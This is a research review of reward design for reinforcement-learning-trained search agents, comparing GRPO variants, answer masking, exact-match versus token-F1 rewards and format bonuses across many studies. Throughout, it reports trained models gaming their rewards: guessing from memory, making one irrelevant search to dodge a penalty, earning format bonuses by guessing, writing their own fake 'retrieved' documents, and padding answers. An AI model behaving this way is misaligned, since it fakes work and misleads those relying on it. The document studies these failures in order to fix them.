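Deng and colleagues conclude that final-answer rewards alone are enough for strong results once training is stable. The table shows average exact match, in percent, on the four multi-hop benchmarks. "Answer masking" is a variant of the fix that gives the final answer's tokens weaker protection.

| Model | Plain GRPO | With LLDS | With LLDS and answer masking |
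|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B base | 19.1 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B instruct | 24.9 | 38.3 | not used |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 14.2 | 25.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 27.7 | 42.4 | not used |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 32.4 | 42.6 | not used |

The gains are large, but plain GRPO is a weak baseline for some of these models. The Qwen2.5 baselines are scores that Jin and colleagues published from before training collapsed, and their PPO version of the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 36.1%. The improvement over that PPO score is 6.3 points, compared with 14.7 over the GRPO baseline.

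An independent comparison partly supports the claim. Wu and colleagues trained agents with several methods, using the same data and search engine. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LLDS averaged 54.70 F1, higher than all four methods that gave credit to individual steps. One of these, Tree-GRPO, branches rollouts from shared beginnings and scored 52.47. LLDS scored two points lower than CalibAdv, which also needs no reward beyond the final answer and format. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, however, LLDS failed to produce a usable agent.

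The two base models in the table that needed answer masking are a bigger problem for the claim, because stability alone did not fix their shallow retrieval. With plain GRPO, the Qwen2.5 base model settled on exactly one search per question. LLDS kept its training from collapsing, but the model still searched only once. The Llama model had learned to answer without searching, and LLDS brought it up to a single search.

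Answer masking raised the Qwen2.5 base model to more than two searches per question, and the Llama model also began to search repeatedly. This is likely because LLDS protects everything in a successful rollout, including the habit of answering after one search. Masking weakens that protection for the answer, so training can move away from the habit.

For the Qwen2.5 base model, protection of the answer starts at zero and reaches full strength once the agent averages two valid searches per question. The reward still depends only on the final answer, but the training procedure now includes a target for how much to search. This simple remedy worked, but the added target makes it hard to count as evidence that the final-answer reward was sufficient by itself.

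*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for the collapse. The study trained small models to call software functions and found that training had inflated the probability of a few control tokens, such as the marker that opens a tool call. The models still had much of their ability but could no longer produce well-formed calls. Alternating reinforcement learning with training on correct examples made the process more stable. These explanations could all be partly right, since Wu and colleagues also found unusually large probability changes around the reasoning marker.

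### Tool calls that fail together

An agent that rarely uses a tool gets few chances to learn from it. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and can choose to run Python code, search the web or zoom in. They trained the models first on worked examples, then with GRPO on a right-or-wrong reward, with eight rollouts per question. About 27% of rollouts used a tool at the start of GRPO training, and the rate stayed between 20% and 35% throughout.

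On about 40% of questions with at least one tool-using rollout, every tool-using rollout failed. The corresponding figure for tool-free rollouts was about 25%. When every tool-using rollout fails, no tool call can get a positive advantage. The advantage is negative if a tool-free rollout succeeded and zero if no rollout did.

A small set of rollouts is more likely to fail entirely than a large one, even if each rollout is equally accurate. If every rollout had a 30% chance of being right, two would both fail 49% of the time, and six would all fail only 12% of the time. Models may also use tools on harder questions. So even if tool-using rollouts all fail more often, that doesn't show that using a tool makes a rollout less accurate. Whatever the cause, GRPO has no successful tool call to reinforce on questions where every tool-using rollout fails.

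AXPO addresses this by retrying failed tool calls. It keeps the model's reasoning up to the tool call, then samples four new versions of the call and everything after it. If one of them succeeds, AXPO credits the original reasoning and scores the new continuations against one another. This adds at most 25% more rollouts. During training, the rate of tool use rose by 28 percentage points with AXPO but stayed near 30% with plain GRPO.

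For the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. On four of these benchmarks, Kang and colleagues also compared AXPO with simpler remedies. Plain GRPO scored 51.9%, GRPO with twice as many rollouts scored 52.4%, and AXPO scored 53.9%. Rewarding the model for using tools lowered the score to 50.8%, so more tool use alone was not enough.

Search was only one of the three tools, and scores on the two search benchmarks rose by only 1.5 and 1.0 points. Tool use was also optional, whereas agents like Search-R1 need to look up most answers. The result applies most directly to agents that have already started answering from memory.

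A related effect can arise even when most rollouts succeed. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a study of models that mostly solve mathematics problems with code, adds up the advantages of all tool-call tokens. In its version of GRPO, the total is negative whenever incorrect rollouts contain more of these tokens per turn than correct ones. Models tend to retry after an error message, which adds tool calls to rollouts that are already going badly.

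Search agents could have the same problem, since their failed rollouts tend to be longer. Suppose a group has rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the success took two searches while each failure took four. The marker that opens a search then receives 2 × 2 = +4 from the success and 16 × −0.5 = −8 from the failures, a total of −4. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the total is only a rough guide to how the model's behaviour will change. In the mathematics experiments, GRPO left the rate of tool use broadly stable, but a growing share of the calls failed to run. The model trained with ReTool, a different method, did drift towards answering without tools, even as its training accuracy improved.

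### From the reward to fewer searches

The account so far is that a single score per rollout leads to misplaced penalties, which make the agent search too little. By definition, GRPO gives all the tokens in a rollout the same advantage. Good evidence shows that this penalises many sound queries and can make correct rollouts less likely. It is less certain that these effects lead to fewer searches. In Deng and colleagues' analysis, the frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the probability of correct rollouts fell, so a fall in that probability does not automatically make an agent search less.

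The most direct evidence is that valid searches rose when Wu and colleagues softened the penalties. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) make a less direct case in *Chaining the Evidence*, using agents trained on hard web-search questions. They argue that rewarding only the final answer lets agents take shortcuts, such as following only a few of a question's hops and ignoring its other conditions.

Zhang and colleagues' scores fit this account. They tested each agent with the 64,000-token limit used in training and then with a limit of 128,000. At the lower limit, GRPO raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average score across four benchmarks from 29.3% to 35.6%. At the higher limit, the model averaged 37.6% before GRPO and 37.0% after it. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. When correct answers also earned credit for supporting evidence, the larger model gained more from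 the higher limit, averaging 38.2% at 64,000 tokens and 43.0% at 128,000. An agent that has learned to finish early gains little from a higher limit, which would explain these results, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

None of these experiments shows how much each possible cause contributes. An agent may search less because guesses earn more reward, as in the three-hop example, or because training keeps penalizing sound queries. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure how often a guess and a full search succeed on the same questions throughout training.

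There is better evidence that a single score discards useful information. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight rollouts for each of 320 training questions. The median share of the required evidence found was 41.97% for correct rollouts and 26.29% for incorrect ones, and the gap opened early. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) maps what an agent finds onto a graph of linked facts. After one step, correct rollouts were on average 1.8 links from the answer, and incorrect ones 2.8. Easier questions probably account for part of both gaps, but early steps clearly differ in how promising they are, and a final-answer reward reflects this only through the eventual result.

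Agents trained this way may not write better queries either. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, the recall of individual queries fell by 4.50 points when a model was trained with the Search-R1 recipe. It also fell with two of the three methods that give finer credit, by 2.79 and 0.53 points, so finer credit does not guarantee better searches.

The same kind of reward can also train an agent to search for too long. Chen and colleagues compared their method, KnowGPO, with plain GRPO on 500 questions. On the questions that only KnowGPO solved, the GRPO agent averaged 11.55 search turns and KnowGPO averaged 9.83. Part of that gap is expected because failed rollouts tend to run long. But in one failed rollout, the GRPO agent reached the correct answer, searched for four more turns, and replaced it with a wrong one.

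## Correct answers reached without the needed search

A final-answer reward can mislead training even when the answer is right. The intended route to "Zurich" takes two searches, one to identify the physicist and one to find where he studied. An agent can also write "Zurich" from memory without searching. Or it might stop after its first search returns a passage that mentions Einstein was once a professor in Zurich but not where he studied. Exact match gives all three rollouts a score of 1.

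Suppose these three rollouts share a GRPO group with two that answer "Bern" and "Berlin". Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.82, so training reinforces the recalled answer and the lucky one as much as the two careful searches. Answering from memory is harmless when the memory is reliable, but it becomes a problem when the habit carries over to questions where the model remembers wrongly or not at all.

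### Training questions with missing evidence

Agents are sometimes rewarded in training for correct answers that they probably didn't find by searching. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao and colleagues looked in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of these agents search for every annotated supporting document from the training and validation sets of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The copy lacked 295,331 of these documents. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 had annotated evidence that no search could retrieve.

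A model trained with the Search-R1 recipe answered 1,697 of these 3,321 questions correctly in at least one of eight rollouts. On 866 of them, nearly 10% of the training set, it gave a mix of right and wrong answers, so these questions affected training. The other questions had no effect on training because their rollouts were either all correct (831 questions) or all wrong (1,624 questions).

In these mixed groups, GRPO reinforces whatever the correct rollouts did, even though the intended evidence was unavailable. If one rollout in eight guesses right, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven get −0.38 each, including any that searched sensibly for the missing document.

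Memory probably explains many of the correct answers, and chance explains others. Whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the older director is a question with only two possible answers, so eight random guesses would almost always include both right and wrong ones. Some correct answers may be legitimate because another passage can contain the same fact as the missing document, so not all 866 groups are necessarily misleading. The study's three other training methods, which all assign credit more finely, had between 698 and 890 such groups.

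Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and retrained all four agents. The table gives each agent's average exact match over five benchmarks on the repaired corpus. One of the methods, GiGPO, compares steps taken from similar points in different rollouts.

| Method | Trained on original corpus | Trained on repaired corpus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 49.49 | 5.80 |
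| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 | 3.12 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 | 5.42 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 | 2.06 |

Most of the gain comes from the multi-hop benchmarks. With the Search-R1 recipe, exact match rose from 60.77% to 70.55% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 42.60% to 42.80% on the single-hop questions of PopQA.

In another test, the researchers removed the missing-document questions, which made up over a third of the training questions. The choice of corpus then changed scores by about one point at most, and every method scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than it had on the original corpus with those questions included. This improvement suggests that the questions had been harming training, not just wasting rollouts.

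The effect on search depth is less clear. Under three of the methods, agents trained on the original corpus searched less than those trained on the repaired one. With the Search-R1 recipe they searched more, averaging 2.23 searches against 1.72.

### Guessing and stopping early

Exact match gives a score of 0 to both refusals and wrong answers, so when an agent can't find the evidence, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and a prompt that allowed it to abstain, then tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the corpus. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate had fallen to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

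In another experiment, Yang, Zeng and Li left the evidence in place but added eight passages that all stated the same answer without support. The published Search-R1 agent then made about 1.9 searches per question, down from 2.49, whether the stated answer was true or false. When it was false, the agent switched to it on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The original model switched on 61%, so most of this tendency to switch existed before reinforcement learning.

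### How much agents rely on memory

Models can answer many questions from memory, even on benchmarks designed to require long searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on BrowseComp with all tools removed. Each model answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models could search, more than half of their queries started from something in their own reasoning that had not appeared in any search result.

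The same study removed all supporting documents from a searchable version of the benchmark. The models then scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search at all. Unhelpful results apparently led them to abandon answers they already knew. This makes the earlier three-hop example more realistic, because guessing beats a full search there only if the agent can't fall back on its guess when the search fails.

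Memory is a limited explanation, because in Liu and colleagues' comparison of six agents, those that missed the gold evidence almost never answered correctly. This is compatible with the earlier result if memory mostly helps an agent decide what to search for, since an agent that suspects the answer can search for it by name. Neither result shows that rewarding final answers caused the reliance on memory, because these models also received many other kinds of training.

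Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, provide more direct evidence. They trained models with the same final-answer reward on either real-world questions or questions about fictional people, such as who the sister of the friend of someone's parent is. They generated the fictional worlds from rules, so the models had nothing to remember about them. They tested the models on paired benchmarks with the same facts, one using real names and the other invented ones. A higher score with real names suggests the model is using its memory.

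For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this gap was 8 points before training. Training on real questions widened it to 11 points, while training on fictional ones eliminated it. Training on fictional questions also eliminated the gap for the larger Qwen2.5 model, but only reduced it from 4.8 to 3.8 points for Llama 3.2 and increased it from 7.0 to 8.4 for Phi-4-mini. Removing memorable facts from training therefore doesn't reliably stop a model from using its memory.

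### Shortcuts in the question itself

A question can also give away its answer through its wording or the sources behind it. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of shortcut and a way to write questions that resist them. The table illustrates each with the Einstein question or a variant of it.

| Shortcut | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence co-coverage | One biography covers both the prize and the studies | Take clues from different sources |
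| Single-clue selectivity | An added clue says that the city is Switzerland's largest | Use clues that fit many candidates |
| Exposed constants | The question names Einstein | Withhold names and blur exact values |
| Prior-knowledge binding | The model thinks of Zurich before searching | Start from obscure subjects |

In one example, a long question asks for a union leader and gives clues about a city, a lake and a pickleball player with the same name. It also mentions that the leader said people want to work, not protest. The agent searched for that phrase, and Jack Munro's name appeared in the results.

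The number of clues or hops therefore says little about how much searching a question needs. The paper makes this precise by calling a set of clues identifying if only one answer satisfies all of them. For a solver that uses no prior knowledge and answers only after verifying such a set,

searches needed ≥ min over identifying sets P of max(M(P), d(P))

M(P) is the smallest number of searches that could return evidence for every clue in P, and d(P) is the number of queries that must run in sequence because each depends on what the previous one found. If a single query can verify an identifying set, one search is enough, even if the question was built from many hops.

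Nobody can compute this minimum on the open web, so Deng, Chen and colleagues take three measurements from successful rollouts. They count the search calls, record whether the model names the answer before it appears in any search result, and note the answer hit time, the first round in which the correct answer appears in either the results or the model's own text. On questions from the public dataset OpenSeeker, the agent made 50.2 calls on average, but the answer appeared after only 2.5 rounds. Calls and rounds are different units, since a round can contain several calls, but much of the searching clearly came after the answer had appeared.

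To write a question, their system starts from an obscure subject, preferably one without an English Wikipedia page, and builds a network of linked facts around it. It combines some facts into new ones that no single page is likely to state, such as that two artists performed at the same venue. It leaves out intermediate names and makes exact values vaguer, so that 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent then attempts the draft question. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 30 calls, the system revises the question to remove the likely shortcut. If the agent fails, the system makes the clues more specific.

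Repairing the drafts that contained shortcuts raised the average number of calls from 28.7 to 55.6 and the answer hit time from 5.4 to 12.1 rounds. But in a manual check of 50 repaired questions, the share with unambiguous wording fell from 98% to 92%. A final-answer reward can penalise a reasonable answer when the question is ambiguous.

The most informative training comparison used four sets of 3,000 rollouts by the same teacher model. Models scored 55.7% on BrowseComp after training on public questions that took an average of 30 calls, and 60.7% after training on public questions that took 100. Training on the new questions, which also took 100 calls, gave 63.9%. Longer searches therefore made a larger difference than switching to the new questions, which may also have differed in other ways, such as their subjects.

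In all of this training, the student imitated the teacher's successful rollouts, including their searches, and no reward favored skipping searches. The experiments show that better questions produce better examples to imitate, but not whether those questions would keep an agent searching under a final-answer reward.

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, tested something closer to that. One model writes questions and another learns to answer them with an ordinary final-answer reward. For each question that needs several passages, a frozen model computes how likely the correct answer is with all the evidence. It then does the same for several shortcuts: no evidence, the starting passage alone, the results of one search, and each passage by itself. The gain is

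g = ℓ(answer | all evidence) − max ℓ(answer | shortcut)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The question writer earns a reward for the gain only if g is positive.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method led to an average exact match of 37.5% over seven benchmarks, compared with 34.3% when the writer's reward depended on how difficult the questions were for the answering model. On MuSiQue, the new method led to a score of 17.2%, compared with 12.1% for the difficulty reward. The answering model had the same kind of reward in both cases, so the improvement came from the questions. Difficulty was a poor guide to whether a question needed searching. In a sample of 100 questions written under the difficulty reward, 48 were answerable without any documents, compared with 5 of 100 for the new method.

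### Filtering out remembered answers

A simpler approach is to take existing questions and drop those the model can answer without searching. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this when training a 106-billion-parameter model. The team had the model attempt each of 36,614 questions eight times with its tools disabled. They dropped every question it answered correctly at least once, which removed roughly a quarter of the set.

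They then gave the model its tools and ran eight more attempts per question. It never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, and neither group would have contributed to training. They kept only questions with one to three correct attempts, which left about 2,200.

Other teams use similar filters with different thresholds. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) dropped questions that a model answered correctly in any of five direct attempts. The filter for DeepResearcher, another search agent, used ten attempts, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) was less strict and kept web questions that a model answered correctly without tools less than 30% of the time.

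Even the strict version lets through some questions the model can answer from memory. If the model recalls an answer one time in ten, all eight tool-free attempts fail 43% of the time. If searching doesn't help with the question, the model would still get one to three of its eight attempts with tools right about 56% of the time, so the question would pass both of Amazon's filters about 24% of the time. The filter also tests only the final answer, so a model that knows who explained the photoelectric effect but not where he studied can still skip the first hop.

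Chang and colleagues added a second safeguard, which gave no positive reward to a rollout with fewer than two successful tool calls. (They had also dropped a bonus for answer format after the model learned to earn it by guessing without using tools.) They acknowledge that the model can still answer from memory after two irrelevant calls, and inspect rollouts for such cases.

After this training stage, the model's score rose from 34.2% to 37.2% on BrowseComp and by 3.4 to 5.4 points on two other search benchmarks. The average number of tool calls fell at first, then recovered as longer rollouts began to succeed more often. Chang and colleagues did not train a version without the filter, so its contribution to the gains is unknown.

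### How far better questions can replace a better reward

Better training questions can make searching earn more reward than guessing. In the three-hop example, a full search succeeded 6.4% of the time and a guess 15%, so GRPO favored guessing. If a filter keeps only questions that the model guesses correctly less than 6.4% of the time, searching earns more without a change to the reward function. The repaired corpus and *Dr. Free* both show that changes of this kind can add several points of accuracy.

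But making guesses fail doesn't raise the success rate of full searches. In that example, the agent would still learn nothing from most groups of full searches. This may be why Chang and colleagues also had to remove questions that the model never solved, even though some of those may have needed the kind of searching it had yet to learn.

New kinds of questions can also introduce new shortcuts. When Kabra and colleagues added constraints to their fictional questions, such as a rare hobby, agents learned to paste the whole question into a single query, because the rare detail was enough to retrieve the right documents. The agents stopped breaking questions into steps, and their scores on real benchmarks fell. Training on real questions still worked better on the older benchmarks, where the facts overlapped with the training data. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 56.7% token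 F1 after training on real questions and 52.2% after training on fictional ones.

Using a better question also would not show which searches were useful. Even if the Einstein question had no shortcuts, the solar panel query would still get the same advantage as the two good queries that followed it.

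## Exact match, partial credit and format bonuses

Designers can change the reward without grading individual searches. They can give partial credit for near-miss answers, or add a bonus for using the right tags or for searching, regardless of what the search returns. These changes can get an agent to start searching and to finish with an answer, but they do little to teach it what to search for.

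### What a format reward can teach

A format reward directly targets malformed queries and missing answer tags, and an agent can earn it long before it can answer hard questions.

But correct tags don't require a good query. Of the five invented rollouts on the Einstein question, only the one with the garbled query would lose a format reward. The other four would get it in full, even though one searched for solar panels, one stopped at Berlin, one repeated a query, and one answered "Bern" without searching.

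In GRPO, a small format reward can also produce as large an advantage as a correct answer. Suppose that five rollouts all end in wrong answers, and that one earns 0.1 for correct tags while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the well-formatted rollout gets an advantage of +2, the same as a single correct answer among five would get under exact match.

### Early tests of format and retrieval rewards

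In a follow-up to Search-R1, which had no format reward, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested whether adding one would help. Their reward was

r = 1, if the answer is correct and so is the format
r = 1 − λ, if only the answer is correct
r = λ, if only the format is correct
r = 0, if both are wrong

The format reward λ is 0.4 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. At 0.4, a correct answer with broken tags earns 0.6 and a wrong answer with perfect tags earns 0.4. If λ were above 0.5, the wrong answer would earn more than the correct one.

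The table shows average exact match over seven benchmarks, in percent. "Instruct" models have already had training in following instructions, and "base" models have not.

| Model | PPO, no format reward | PPO, format reward | GRPO, no format reward | GRPO, format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
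| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

The format reward raised the score in eight of the twelve comparisons. The three largest gains, of 7 to 9 points, were all in base models. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the base models' weaker ability to follow instructions. For the instruct models, the score fell as often as it rose.

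In Search-R1, the 3-billion-parameter base model had barely beaten a single search on MuSiQue. With PPO and the format reward, its MuSiQue score rose from 4.9% to 15.0% and its Bamboogle score from 8.8% to 32.3%. On the single-hop Natural Questions, it gained only about two points. The larger gains on the multi-hop benchmarks suggest that the format reward helped the model continue searching after its first search, though accuracy alone can't confirm this.

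In tests on the 7-billion-parameter base model, a small reward weight λ had little effect. Larger values sped up learning, but a very large one lowered final accuracy, probably because training favored the format over the answer.

The same study tested a simple retrieval reward, which gave the agent an extra 0.1 if its answer was wrong but correctly formatted and the correct answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, average exact match fell from 38.9% to 34.0% with PPO and rose from 38.2% to 38.5% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell by 1.5 points with PPO and 1.0 with GRPO. Larger retrieval rewards reduced performance more.

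Jin and colleagues conclude that retrieval rewards are unnecessary because good queries already lead to correct answers, and therefore to reward, but their test is narrower than that conclusion. On the Einstein question, a first search that found the physicist's name would earn nothing unless a passage also mentioned Zurich, so this reward doesn't help with the first hop. It also applies only to rollouts that end in a wrong answer. The result counts against this particular reward, but we can infer less from it about rewards for finding the evidence for each hop.

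### A format bonus earned by guessing

Chang and colleagues dropped the format bonus from the training of Amazon's Rufus-Air. It had rewarded the model for putting its final answer in a box, as the prompt required. This created an incentive to guess, because a guess earned the bonus almost immediately, while a rollout could include up to 100 tool calls and might run out of budget before reaching an answer.

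The revised reward still penalizes bad formatting but no longer gives credit for good formatting alone. A language model scores the answer from 0 to 1, and malformed tool calls reduce that score by up to half. A wrong answer with perfect formatting therefore scores 0. A rollout that uses up its budget without answering gets a reward of −0.1. The requirement of two successful tool calls also applies.

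Chang and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because their judge's partial credit was noisy. With the division, a lone success in one of their groups of 16 would get an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the other rollouts by 1.0 or by 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to a small format bonus. In a paired comparison, the version without the division scored between 55.8% and 64.8% on held-out questions during training, against 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

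### Three rewards on a small model

In the most controlled comparison of answer scores, Jayadas and colleagues trained the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO on MuSiQue. The reward was exact match, token F1, or token F1 with ReSearch's 0.1 floor for wrong answers in the correct format. They ran each reward with three random seeds, which determine question order and rollout sampling, and kept everything else the same.

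The table gives the average exact match (%) over seven benchmarks for each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The last column gives the share of rollouts that ended without a usable answer on the four multi-hop benchmarks.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 22.8 |
| Token F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 12.7 |
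| Token F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 5.0 |

Training with any of the three rewards raised accuracy far above the untrained model's 9.2%. But the model trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest with every seed, even though the test also used exact match.

The exact-match agent made more tool calls than the other two and often failed to finish, so its problem was not too few searches. At the end of training in the longest runs, it still averaged 6.2 calls per question, compared with 3.4 for token F1 and 4.3 for the version with the floor. About 36% of its rollouts were still hitting the length limit, against about 1% for the others.

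When it finished, the exact-match agent was right 38.6% of the time at two searches, where accuracy peaked, compared with 37.8% for token F1 and 34.1% with the floor. This comparison may favor the exact-match agent, since the questions it failed to finish were probably harder than average.

One likely cause is that exact match gives 0 to both a wrong answer and a missing one, so an agent gets no reward for finishing unless its answer is correct. Token F1 rewards a partly correct answer, and the floor rewards any answer in the correct format. Jayadas and colleagues also suspect that exact match produced more groups with equal scores, which provide no learning signal for GRPO, but they did not record how often this happened.

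The floor, a format reward, did little for accuracy. With seed 42, it raised the share of rollouts with a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact match rose by only 0.9 points. Averaged over the three seeds, the floor added 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over the exact-match reward therefore came from partial credit. In the rollouts the team inspected, the main remaining failure under all three rewards was that the agent did not identify the bridge entity.

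The floor also makes training curves misleading. In the seed-44 runs, the version with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three, at 0.358, but the extra reward came from wrong answers that were correctly formatted. Its best exact-match rate during training was the lowest, at 20.5%, compared with 21.6% and 21.9% for the other two.

### How far the result goes

The experiment covers one small model and one training dataset. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last with all three seeds one time in 27, and any one of the three rewards would do so one time in nine. The ranking is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

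Exact match may also just be slow to start. The 180-step cut-off is a little over half of one pass through the training data, and some runs went further. With seed 44, the exact-match agent recovered to 31.8% by step 310, slightly ahead of the version with the floor, which reached 30.9%. Token F1 was still ahead of both, at 35.2%.

Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report its score. This inflates every score, perhaps unequally. They say that only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and token F1 with seed 44 is clearly too large for this to explain. They add that larger groups of rollouts might fix the problem as well as a different reward would, since a larger group is more likely than a group of five to contain an exact match.

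### When partial credit led to missing answers

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the Search-R1 setup with PPO. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Test score | Exact-match reward | Token-F1 reward | Token F1 with penalties |
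|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Exact match | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| 7B | Token F1 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 52.5 |
| 3B | Exact match | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| 3B | Token F1 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 40.0 |

Training on token F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when performance was measured by token F1. When training collapsed, the agent answered a much smaller share of questions, but its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly stable, a pattern Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance.

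Their remedy subtracts a small amount for leaving out either kind of action:

r = F1 − 0.1 × (1 if the agent never searched) − 0.1 × (1 if it gave no answer)

With these penalties, training stayed stable and token F1 overtook exact match for both models. The gain on the exact-match test was 0.7 points for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller one. But Xu and colleagues always applied the two penalties together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. They also didn't add the penalties to the exact-match reward, which might have improved it too.

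The no-search penalty makes guessing less attractive, but it is easy to avoid. In the earlier three-hop example, a guess was worth 0.15 on average and a full search 0.064. The penalty lowers the value of a guess to 0.05, which makes the full search slightly more valuable. But an agent can avoid the penalty by making one irrelevant search before guessing, which raises the value of the guess back to 0.15.

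Many agents with shallow retrieval do search once, so the no-search penalty would not apply to them. When Xu and colleagues compared three training algorithms using an exact-match reward, the 3-billion-parameter model settled on a single search per question with all three, even on multi-hop questions.

### What might reconcile the two studies

The two studies rank the rewards differently, but in both, the agent trained with the lower-scoring reward often failed to answer, while the answers it did give were reasonably accurate. Neither study's performance gap is good evidence that one reward trains agents to search better than the other.

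Xu and colleagues explain answer avoidance by the fact that a missing answer is penalized no more than a wrong one. But this is also true of exact match, and token F1 gives an agent more reason to answer because a partly correct answer earns some reward. Their explanation accounts for why avoidance is possible, but not for why it appeared with token F1.

Xu and colleagues also saw collapse with exact match instead of token F1, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a prompt that required reasoning between tags before each action. The model gradually filled its output with redundant reasoning tags, and late in training it failed to search or refused to answer questions it could answer. A simpler prompt, which let the model search or answer directly, prevented this collapse and raised average exact match from 40.3% to 42.2%. Xu and colleagues used the simpler prompt for their reward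 comparison, so the effect of the reward may depend on the prompt.

The format floor doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because the 0.8-billion-parameter model trained on plain token F1 had no floor and did not collapse. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows what triggers answer avoidance. The models' starting behavior may be one factor. Between 72% and 75% of the small model's first rollouts had no valid answer, so learning to finish with one was an easy way to earn more reward. The studies also differ in their training questions and algorithms.

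A third comparison favors token F1. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward and measured exact match on three benchmarks. Token F1 led by 3 points on HotpotQA (58.0% against 55.0%) but by 26.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (55.4% against 29.0%). The rewards differed in more than partial credit, because the exact-match reward gave wrong answers −1 instead of 0. Both rewards also carried a penalty of 2 for breaking format rules, which required answer tags, so a missing answer was heavily penalized in either case.

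They also tried rewarding any answer that contained the reference answer. This was nearly as accurate as rewarding token F1, but the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information.

A more direct test would add the same penalty for missing answers to exact match and token F1, in both the small-model and the Search-R1 setups. If the gap between the two rewards disappeared, it would have come from how often agents finish with an answer rather than from partial credit.

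### Paying for the act of searching

Some designers reward searching itself. In the first stage of R1-Searcher, the agent earns 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, regardless of its answer. This stage uses 350 questions, compared with 8,148 for the second stage, which rewards the answer instead.

The first stage gives the agent a chance to discover that searching helps. When Song and colleagues skipped it, their Llama model answered without ever searching. Jin and colleagues saw a related problem in a 7-billion-parameter model already trained heavily on reasoning. It rarely searched early on, so it had few successful searches to learn from. It learned slowly with PPO, reaching 34.4% average exact match, while with GRPO its training collapsed and it reached 10.0%.

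But a reward for searching is the same for every query. The solar panel query would earn the full 0.5 in R1-Searcher's first stage, and a second search would add nothing. Agents can also fake a search if the rules allow it. Song and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote its own "retrieved" documents without sending a query, so they changed the format rules to forbid this.

Rewarding an agent for making more search calls is not always useful, as Jin and colleagues' experiment with different search engines shows. When they trained an agent with an engine that returned random passages, a final-answer reward soon taught it to stop searching. A bonus for each call would have kept encouraging those useless searches. With BM25, an older method that matches words, the agent searched more and more often to make up for poor results. It averaged 35.2% exact match, compared with 43.0% for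 an agent trained with the stronger E5 retriever.

### Paying less for each extra search

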